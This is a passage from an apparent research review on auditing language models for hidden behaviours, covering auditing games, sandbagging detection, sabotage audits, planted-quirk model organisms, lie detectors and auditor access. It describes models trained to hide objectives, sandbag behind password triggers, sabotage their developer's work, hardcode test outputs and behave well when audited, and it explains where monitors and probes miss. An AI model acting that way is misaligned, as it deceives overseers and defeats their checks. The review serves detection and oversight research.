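Anthropic ran the auditing game that most later ones build on, and published it in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It trained a model to pursue whatever its reward model (the system that scores answers during training) would rate highly, and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one way teams identified it. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active "features" with readable labels, and inspected which features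 were active.

The auditors did well, but the result came from one model, and the game included no harmless models, so the result can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Human teams also can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so later work replaced them with AI agents, which start each run without knowing it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

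### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest set of targets for such agents. They took 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so each was then trained not to admit it, half by imitating good answers only and half from both good and bad answers.

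The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. With 13 set-ups and 16 runs per target in each, the averages are fairly precise:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
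| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are fixed, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a tool that holds many probing conversations | 30.9% |
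| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The best one's success depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. It found 83% to 87% of the behaviours planted with documents, probably because a model trained on documents tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text. For models trained on conversations and on both good and bad answers, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

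The five white-box set-ups showed a similar dependence. Two added a direction to the activations. The other three read the activations with sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into next-token predictions) or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

| Source of the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average change from a white-box tool |
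|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good answers only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Good answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good and bad answers | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Good and bad answers | −3.8 points |

White-box tools helped the agent on the first kind of model, but the agent did better without them on the last two kinds. An auditor who had tested the tools only on the first kind would have wrongly concluded that they help in general.

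Neither 35.5% nor 58% is a valid estimate of a real audit's detection rate. The agent was allowed a generous ten guesses, and every target had a planted behaviour, so the tests could not measure false positives. A more capable agent would probably do better, though.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

Extra information can make an investigator perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can surface good evidence without helping the agent that has it.

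In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it, which largely explains why the tool did so much better when another model wrote the prompts. Some other tools distract the agent. The honesty direction often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. With Petri's reports, the agent detected a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

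The hardest step was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong hint in hindsight, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

The same tool did help in other cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with two of the black-box tools.

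A detection rate therefore describes a particular combination of tool, investigator and target. A developer who reports that a tool "reveals" planted behaviours may only mean that someone who already knew what they were could see them in the output.

### Harmless models and false alarms

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game in which the blue team could also be wrong about harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe it. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. The red team produced two sandbagging models that performed well only when the prompt contained a secret password, and three harmless models with odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training access, then 80 more in which it could also train the models. It reported how likely it thought each model was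 to be sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a weaker model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

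After the first phase, the team had judged one of the five models correctly and was willing to deploy only Cedar. After the second phase, it had judged two correctly. A trigger can be as small as Oak's password, which was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools.

The blue team had relied mostly on transcripts and prompting. The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce a weaker model's token probabilities, so its wrong answers looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. Probes for deception pointed to sandbagging in one model and would have improved the blue team's answers somewhat. But the probes also responded to harmless habits, which the red team had chosen partly to trigger them, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough.

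Training worked better, and a single worked example from the test itself was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks during the game and did so only afterwards. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in performance doesn't prove sandbagging. This matters a great deal for a claim that the model contains a mechanism for hiding its abilities, but may not matter much to an auditor who only needs to know what the model can do.

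Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates. The red team was also trying to evade detection, as a dishonest developer might. The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, suggests that a model might be easier to catch if it had to reason about when to underperform.

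### A positive control for a real audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release model audit on three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two harmless versions.

An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to study the results and correctly identified all five models. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had recorded clear examples for the other two, but these did not stand out in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other minor misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring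 conversations.

This supports only a fairly narrow claim, because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance that looks like honest error to be much harder to find. They also note that a model might behave well whenever it detects an audit.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose 10% of models like the one under audit contain some mechanism, the audit detects it 60% of the time, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of models without it. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the mechanism and the audit misses 40 of them. Of the other 900, it clears 855. There are then 895 clean reports, of which 40 are wrong, or about 4.5%. In general, with prior probability $p$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

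$$\Pr(\text{present} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The clean audit has cut the risk by a little more than half. A better detection rate helps, but the risk falls slowly until the rate is very high:

| Detection rate | Chance the mechanism is present after a clean audit | Chance it is present after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
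| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

To get the risk below 1%, the audit would have to detect more than 91% of cases. This result depends heavily on the 10% prior, which is an assumption. With a 60% detection rate, the risk remaining after a clean audit is about 0.4% for a 1% prior and about 30% for a 50% prior. An audit report should therefore state its detection and false-alarm rates and let readers supply their own prior.

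Those rates are uncertain. Anthropic's audit caught three saboteurs out of three, but a method that catches only 37% of them would do that about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches more than 90% of planted mechanisms, an auditor would need to catch 29 out of 29. Clearing two harmless models out of two only rules out false-alarm rates above about 78%, at the same confidence level.

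Repeating the audit may not help much either, because misses tend to cluster. In AuditBench, chat alone found the concern for animal welfare in nearly every run and some other behaviours almost never. If a method always finds 60% of mechanisms and never finds the rest, running it again leaves the risk near 4.5%. The risk would fall to 1.9% after two clean results if the audits missed things independently, each with a 60% detection rate. A second audit is worth more if it uses a different method, but no number of searches helps against a provably undetectable backdoor.

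### How the planting affects the result

All this assumes that the planted mechanisms are as hard to find as the ones the auditor is worried about. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a mechanism affects how easy it is to find. They trained 61 small models of about a billion parameters each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks should then have been about equally easy to find.

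Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by distillation. To distill a quirk, the researchers trained a fresh model from another family on a quirky model's answers. The rate fell to 5.6% for models distilled from a quirky model that had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. One possible reason for the gap is that the usual training data are written in an unnatural style that affects the activations, and distilled models aren't trained on those data. If these were an audit's detection rates, with the same prior and false-alarm rate as before, a clean result would leave a risk of 6.4% with a detection rate of 41.1%, and 8.9% with a detection rate of 16.3%.

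The researchers also mixed the quirk into the data for one stage of a model's original training, which is probably closest to how an unwanted behaviour would arise by accident. These models were often among the hardest to interpret. The tools worked best when they could compare the model with a version from before the quirk was added, which an auditor of a frontier model may not have.

Planting a mechanism can also damage the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models with a planted decision rule. They found that the models' conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining the models on pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of this damage. The logit lens tended to recover the planted rule better in models whose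 general knowledge and conversation had improved more.

Wang and colleagues' own models suggest that there is no general rule about whether realistic models are easier to audit. Szablewski and colleagues found with distillation that they were harder to audit. Wang and colleagues planted one of three biases in each model, all in a medical setting: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, and giving Asian patients lower doses. Across 163 models, an auditing agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. A variant of the logit lens revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). Something else about the training could explain these correlations, but they rule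 out a simple correction for damage to a model's abilities.

An easy repair is to scale down the weights that the planting added. In one model with the age bias, scaling them to 80% left the bias as strong as before while moving the model's other abilities back towards the original. An auditor choosing positive controls could ask for this scaling and for several training methods per behaviour, since a single method can make any tool look good or bad.

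### Blind spots in the reader

Tools that learn to read activations can also fail because of their own training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it, and then trained activation oracles on these models. One would expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf".

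For models trained only on the secret-word game, oracles did worst when they were trained on a model with the same secret, recovering the exact word 35% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on the original model, before it had a secret, 94%. A simple probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information was present but missing from the oracle's answer. Removing the oracle's training from a group of middle layers partly restored the answer.

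The experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints. Still, it is natural to train a reader on the model under audit, and doing so could hide the one concept that is always present in that model. It would be safer to add a second reader trained on an earlier version of the model, if one exists, and to test both readers on planted secrets.

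### Behaviours that nobody planted

Detection rates for behaviours that arise in ordinary training are hard to measure because nobody has a full list of them. As a partial substitute, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising answers to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to test what caused each answer. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them that way. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

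They then gave another model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictor models could also use one of three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a related tool that describes activations in words. All three kinds had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. Here, none improved the predictions for either of the two main models studied, with any of three families of predictor.

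Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A planted quirk often shows up as an active concept unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word the prompt never mentions, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. When a behaviour arises naturally, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but the tool that describes activations in words stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

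This result is not a detection rate for natural mechanisms. The predictor already knew the behaviour and a candidate cause, whereas an auditor has to discover both, and every behaviour had a cause that editing the prompt could reveal. The test also excluded activation patching and other interventions, because they would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Even so, the result removes the main reason for assuming that a tool's success on planted behaviours will carry over to natural ones. Until someone shows that it does, an auditor should treat detection rates from planted behaviours as optimistic for tools that only read activations.

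### From the behaviour to the mechanism

An agent in AuditBench succeeds when it correctly describes a behaviour, such as "this model favours Russia in policy discussions". It doesn't have to identify which components produce the behaviour, and the researchers who planted it don't know this themselves. They know what they trained the model to do, and that subtracting the weights they added would undo it, but this only narrows the cause to everything the model learned in the extra training. Two models with the same planted behaviour could easily produce it through different mechanisms, just as ordinary models use different mechanisms to recall capitals.

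The detection rates in these games therefore measure how often auditors find behaviours. They don't measure how often auditors correctly find a behaviour but attribute it to the wrong component. Measuring that would require models whose internal workings are known in advance, such as circuits that researchers have written by hand or small transformers that sort and count by a known algorithm. These examples are far simpler than a chat model.

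Finding the behaviour is still useful because it shows the auditor which prompts to use. An auditor who knows that a model favours one country can collect prompts that bring this out, look for a direction or set of heads that carries it, and test the finding by ablating that direction or those heads on new prompts. If the search for the behaviour finds nothing, the auditor has nothing to ablate and can report only a clean result with its estimated miss rate.

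## Experiments on how much access, data and compute an audit needs

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than prompt the models, read the replies and consult a few documents. Casper and colleagues argued at the time that a rigorous audit requires more access than this.

A language model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who learns what the auditors will test can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box auditors also can't separate the model from the software around it, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter on its output. Many of the best methods for finding inputs that make a model fail need gradients, which black-box auditors don't have. Several of the most effective attacks on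 GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a method on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones.

Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations. The reasoning is sound, but auditors would rarely get this result. The user's words are in the prompt, and a capable model will almost certainly represent their meaning, whether or not it panders.

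These arguments show that some tests are impossible without internal access, but not how much better an auditor does with it or whether more prompts could make up for not having it.

### Trading access for data and compute

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained a small neural network, the detector, to work out something an auditor might want to know about a model from whatever the auditor can see. They repeated this with many combinations of access, data and compute to measure how much of each an audit needs. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's output. Higher levels add its raw score or token probabilities, and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the number of parameters in the detector.

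If a few queries with deep access give the same score as many queries with shallow access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. Each score is a lower bound on what the resources allow, because a better detector might score higher with the same resources.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\big|,$$

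where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $a$ is the group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Using more queries (up to 100) reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the detector had at least 10,000 parameters. A bigger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. This isn't surprising, because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs.

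The second task was to catch a developer who falsifies responses. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to give the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gets 0.5.

Detectors that saw only the model's predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Averaged over the different amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it still carries details of the input that later layers have lost. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

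In this experiment the auditor has to rely on activations that the developer reports. An auditor with the weights could run the query and compare the answers without a detector. The simulated developer also returned genuine activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect inventing several layers of consistent activations to be harder than inventing an output, but they didn't test this.

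### Detecting lies

The third task used four open chat models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asked whether some statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise got right. The detector saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table gives average scores across the four models:

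| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A detector that used one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one that used no hidden layers and 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit of using hidden layers came from the one closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

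The results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With only the text of the reply, the score was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule about access based on one of these models could easily be wrong for another.

The comparison probably also understates what an auditor can do with text alone. The detectors used only a compressed count of the words in each question and reply, with no outside information. A person or a language model could presumably catch many of these lies by checking the facts.

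Goyal and colleagues then tried the same detectors on lies that arose in other ways. A model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, changed its answer under similar pressure, or contradicted how it had described itself. With full access and the most data, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On answers changed under pressure, they did no better than guessing (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral).

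Extra data usually made this slightly worse. For detectors with access to hidden layers, the score on new lies held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while the score on familiar lies kept rising. A plausible explanation is that the detectors learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive in the activations. On Llama, the drop was smallest for false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also contain an instruction to lie.

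An auditor who had tested only the familiar lies would have seen a score of 0.99 and might have certified the detector as a general one. Even a detector that worked on every kind of lie would not show what makes the model lie, because it would be a probe and not a causal test.

Access to one layer near the output was nearly enough to detect familiar lies, but an auditor with only that access can't ablate a head or patch a neuron earlier in the model. The lie-detection result therefore doesn't justify a developer limiting an audit of mechanisms to one layer. Goyal and colleagues leave the study of access to weights and training data for future work.

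The results are also evidence against setting one level of access for all audits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It suggests that the highest level may suit models with a sharp increase in capabilities, or cases where deployment depends on the results. This is a reasonable way to match access to risk. However, a fairness audit of a very risky model may still need more queries but no access to activations, while an auditor testing a modest claim about one attention head needs to be able to change that head.

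### When queries are enough

Seeing the weights adds almost nothing to some audits. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some made predictions that jumped implausibly at a certain age, blood pressure or delay in treatment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models without being told that any had a planted flaw. It could send a model data for invented patients and run calculations on the predictions, but it couldn't see the model itself.

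GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), typically with about 12 rounds of calculation. A script that Liu and Yang wrote with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24 flaws. In a side experiment on two neural networks without flaws, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a simplified formula for each network's predictions. The formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the predictions when GPT-6 Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it could only query the networks.

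These models had only 25 inputs, and the planted subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients, so well-chosen queries would soon reach them. The same approach would be much less likely to find a trigger that appears in one prompt in a billion. The experiment also says little about whether weights help auditors to find flaws, because the only runs with weights were on unflawed networks. In fact, the flaws had no internal mechanism to find. Liu and Yang added them to the finished prediction:

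$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x).$$

The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these were real but small jumps in the predictions, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor who can only query the model would need to check such reports with more queries before including them in a finding.

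### Internal evidence from the wrong case

More access gives auditors more evidence, but they may not use it properly. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether a language model that writes audit reports detects when its internal evidence is irrelevant. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, received 60 passages from AI laws and policies and had to identify the issues in each one and cite evidence for its findings.

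Some reports could draw on notes and quotations taken from the passage. Others could draw on internal evidence about how a second model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, including labels from sparse autoencoders and readings from the logit lens. In a control condition, Yoo replaced the internal evidence with evidence from a different passage and didn't tell the writer. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5, where a high score is good except for misuse of evidence:

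| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

All 60 reports with evidence from the wrong case got the worst possible score for misuse, yet 39 of them scored at least 4 for correctness. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The writer cited an average of 9.65 items per report when the evidence came from the wrong case and 10.13 when it came from the right one, so a long list of citations to a model's internals does not indicate a good audit.

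The reports could be correct because the passage contained the answer. An audit of a mechanism has no such passage, so irrelevant evidence might well lead to a wrong conclusion. But Yoo tested only one small writer model, and human auditors might do better. The apparent advantage of combining both kinds of evidence is also uncertain, because those reports had about 23 items available, while reports based on the notes alone had about three.

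Yoo also ran activation patching on Gemma. The reports' writer had cited 93% of the sparse autoencoder labels available to it, but patching gave a much narrower result than those citations suggested. On questions about whether a rule requires, permits or forbids something, patching the last token at layers 7 and 8 restored about 20% and 14% of the lost margin. The effect no longer passed Yoo's threshold when the prompt was reworded. On questions about who holds authority, no location passed the threshold.

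An auditor can run the same control on a real report by giving the report's writer internal evidence from another model or another behaviour. If the writer still reaches the same conclusion, the conclusion didn't depend on the internal evidence, and the report shouldn't cite that evidence as support.

### When the auditor needs the training history

Complete access to the finished weights still leaves some questions unanswered. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, set out how to audit the claim that a system's symbols are connected to the things they refer to. They separate what a mechanism contributes now from why training kept it. The present contribution of a mechanism $M$ is

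$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid M \text{ on}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid M \text{ off}),$$

which an auditor can measure by ablation. In one example, an agent learned to follow commands such as "RED WEST", which means going to the spot just west of a red landmark. It succeeded on seven of eight commands. When Quigley and Maynard disabled the step that combines the direction with the colour, it succeeded on none, so the contribution is 7/8, or 0.875. They nevertheless list the reason that training kept this step as "uncertified".

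Ablation can mislead in both directions about whether training kept a mechanism because it helped. Removing a mechanism may reduce success even if it arose as a by-product of something else that training rewarded. Removing one that training did keep because it helped may change nothing if a backup takes over. A mechanism can also outlast its original purpose if something else now keeps it in place.

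In principle, two different training histories could produce exactly the same weights, and experiments on those weights could not then establish which history occurred. This matters if the auditor is asked, for example, whether poisoned data caused a behaviour, or whether a model refuses harmful requests because its developer rewarded refusal. The auditor can use different records to answer different parts of such a question.

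Training data can show whether the model saw a certain kind of example. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found child-abuse material in widely used datasets. EleutherAI's *third party evals* shows that auditors can search private data without seeing it. An outside evaluator wrote search code using mock data, and EleutherAI, a research group, checked the code and ran it on more than 200,000 private documents. The keyword search looked for three biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. For influenza, it found 57% of the relevant documents, and only 21% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A keyword search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the data contain no relevant documents. Finding an example also doesn't show that it affected the model.

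An auditor can find out when a mechanism appeared by ablating the same component in each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and seeing when the ablation begins to change the model's behavior. If the component already contributed to that behavior before the developer started training the model to refuse, refusal training can't have created the mechanism, though it may have strengthened it.

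Retraining comes closest to a causal test, because the auditor can change the data or the rewards and see whether the mechanism still develops. The auditor should repeat this with several random seeds, since training runs that differ only in the seed can produce different circuits. Retraining a frontier model from the beginning would rarely be practical. With a checkpoint from just before the stage in question, the auditor could repeat only that stage, with much less compute, but couldn't test the effects of earlier training.

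The auditor still has to explain what it means for training to "keep" a mechanism. Quigley and Maynard point out that gradient methods calculate changes to a single model, whereas selection usually means choosing among variants. They want anyone who certifies a mechanism's history to state which account of training they are assuming.

### The minimum access for each claim

The table lists what an auditor needs for five kinds of claim. "Read" and "write" refer to the model's internals, except in the last row, where they refer to the training materials. The auditor can "run" a test without receiving everything it produces. The final column shows whether the entry is based on experiment or reasoning.

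| Claim | Read | Write | Run | Receive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some information is readable in the activations | Activations from at least one suitable layer | Nothing | A classifier, trained and tested on different labelled prompts | Its scores on the test prompts | Experiment, in four language models |
| A component contributes to a behaviour | Its activations on the prompts that supply replacements | Its activation | Ablation or patching, with controls | The outcome of each trial | Experiment that this is enough; mostly reasoning that less is not |
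| A circuit is the smallest of its type | Activations of every component of that type | Every set up to the size of the circuit | Trials on the circuit and on all smaller sets | The outcome of each trial, by set | Experiment for pairs of attention heads; reasoning for larger sets |
| No mechanism in a declared class has an effect | Activations of the whole class, or the weights for a formal proof | Every member of the class, unless a proof covers them | Exhaustive trials or a verifier | The outcomes or the proof | Experiment for single heads, pairs of heads and small image models; reasoning for broader classes |
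| Training produced or kept a mechanism for a stated reason | Data, rewards, code and checkpoints | The data or the rewards | Retraining, and ablation in each checkpoint | The retrained models or their test results | Reasoning |

The claim that the second row requires write access rests mostly on logic. He and colleagues' experiment gives it some support, because recordings alone were not enough in their five-unit network.

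In the fourth row, a formal proof like Pham and Sun's requires the weights, but for exhaustive trials like those of He and colleagues, the auditor only needs to receive the outcomes.

An auditor needs to receive little information to check a causal claim. If the developer proposed the direction, the auditor could in principle issue one of the refusal certificates from at most 200 yes-or-no answers, without receiving any weights or activations. The auditor would still need good reason to believe those answers, and would need more access to find the direction independently.

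### Running interventions without holding the weights

Remote tools can give auditors this kind of access. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a way to run experiments on a model that sits on someone else's servers. NNsight is the software the researcher uses, and NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service in the United States that hosts the models. An experiment has three steps:

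1. The researcher writes code that names the activations to read or change. One example sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model completes "The truth is the".
2. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations, which records where each one takes values from the model and where it puts them back.
3. The server runs the model with those operations inserted and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In the example, the three neurons reverse the meaning of the model's output, so it can produce "lie" instead of "truth".

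The same system can compute gradients, alter weights and run training loops, so it supports the experiments in the first three rows of the table and many in the fourth. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers it free to researchers who have a US affiliation or collaborator.

Running interventions this way is also fast. On a machine with four H100 chips, NNsight patched a batch of 32 Mary-and-John prompts in Llama 3.1 8B in about a third of a second. Using NDIF remotely adds a roughly constant delay, but the user doesn't have to load the model. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, patching was faster through NDIF than on the researchers' own cluster.

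At a third of a second per set, an auditor could test all 165,600 pairs of heads in Qwen2.5 3B in about 15 hours. Testing all 31.7 million sets of three would take about four months. These estimates are rough because the speed comes from a different model and an auditor could divide the work among several machines. But they suggest that compute is only a minor obstacle to testing a single causal claim, though it soon becomes a serious one for claims about the smallest circuit.

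NDIF hosts only models whose weights are already public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to offer the same service for closed models. Garçon, an internal Anthropic system described in 2021, similarly lets the company's researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster.

A service for outside auditors would need stronger protection for the weights. NDIF stops users from interfering with each other or permanently changing the shared model, but it has no need to keep public weights secret. Casper and colleagues warn that even an interface that never releases the weights could let someone reconstruct them. Suppose part of a model computes $y = Wh$, and an auditor can set $h$ and read $y$. Then

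$$h = (1, 0, 0, \ldots) \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = \text{the first column of } W.$$

Moving the 1 to the next position reveals the next column. In GPT-2 small, $h$ has 768 entries, so 768 runs would reveal the whole matrix. A developer could reduce this risk by returning only whether each answer switched, or by reviewing requests for raw activations. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone else settle the dispute.

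A developer that reviews the auditor's code learns what the test is and could train the model to pass it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) kept both sides' secrets by testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts data while processing it. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the test prompts. Either side can also hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost.

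Trask and colleagues ran ordinary test prompts and didn't look inside the model. The same arrangement could probably support causal tests that use patching, because patching consists of copying and adding lists of numbers, which approved functions could do. The auditor might then keep the prompts secret and receive only the outcomes, while the developer keeps the weights.

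## Findings about mechanisms in released models

Anyone with enough hardware can experiment on the internals of a model whose weights are public. For closed models, most published findings about internals come from the developers. In either case, an auditor should first ask whether the investigators changed the suspected component or only read it. A finding is also more credible if a control could have exposed a mistake, if other people can repeat the experiment, and if the investigators have no stake in the result.

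### Sparse autoencoders

Before changing a component, an investigator has to find one worth changing. One common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx \hat h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_K d_K.$$

Researchers call each direction $d_j$ a feature, and $z_j$ is how active that feature is on a given token. An encoder computes the $z$ values from $h$, and a decoder stores the directions. Training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping nearly all the $z$ values at zero. Of 65,536 features, perhaps 100 to 200 are active on any one token.

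To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect the passages that activate it most. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) give the example of a feature that responds to "spread a false rumour about a classmate" and "phishing email to steal passwords". A language model wrote the feature's label, which describes deceptive or harmful requests. Wu and Che treat such labels as hypotheses because a label can be too broad or reflect a superficial cue.

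An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers only one model, so each new model needs its own autoencoder and new feature labels. The features also don't show whether they are specific to that model or common to most models.

### A shared library of features

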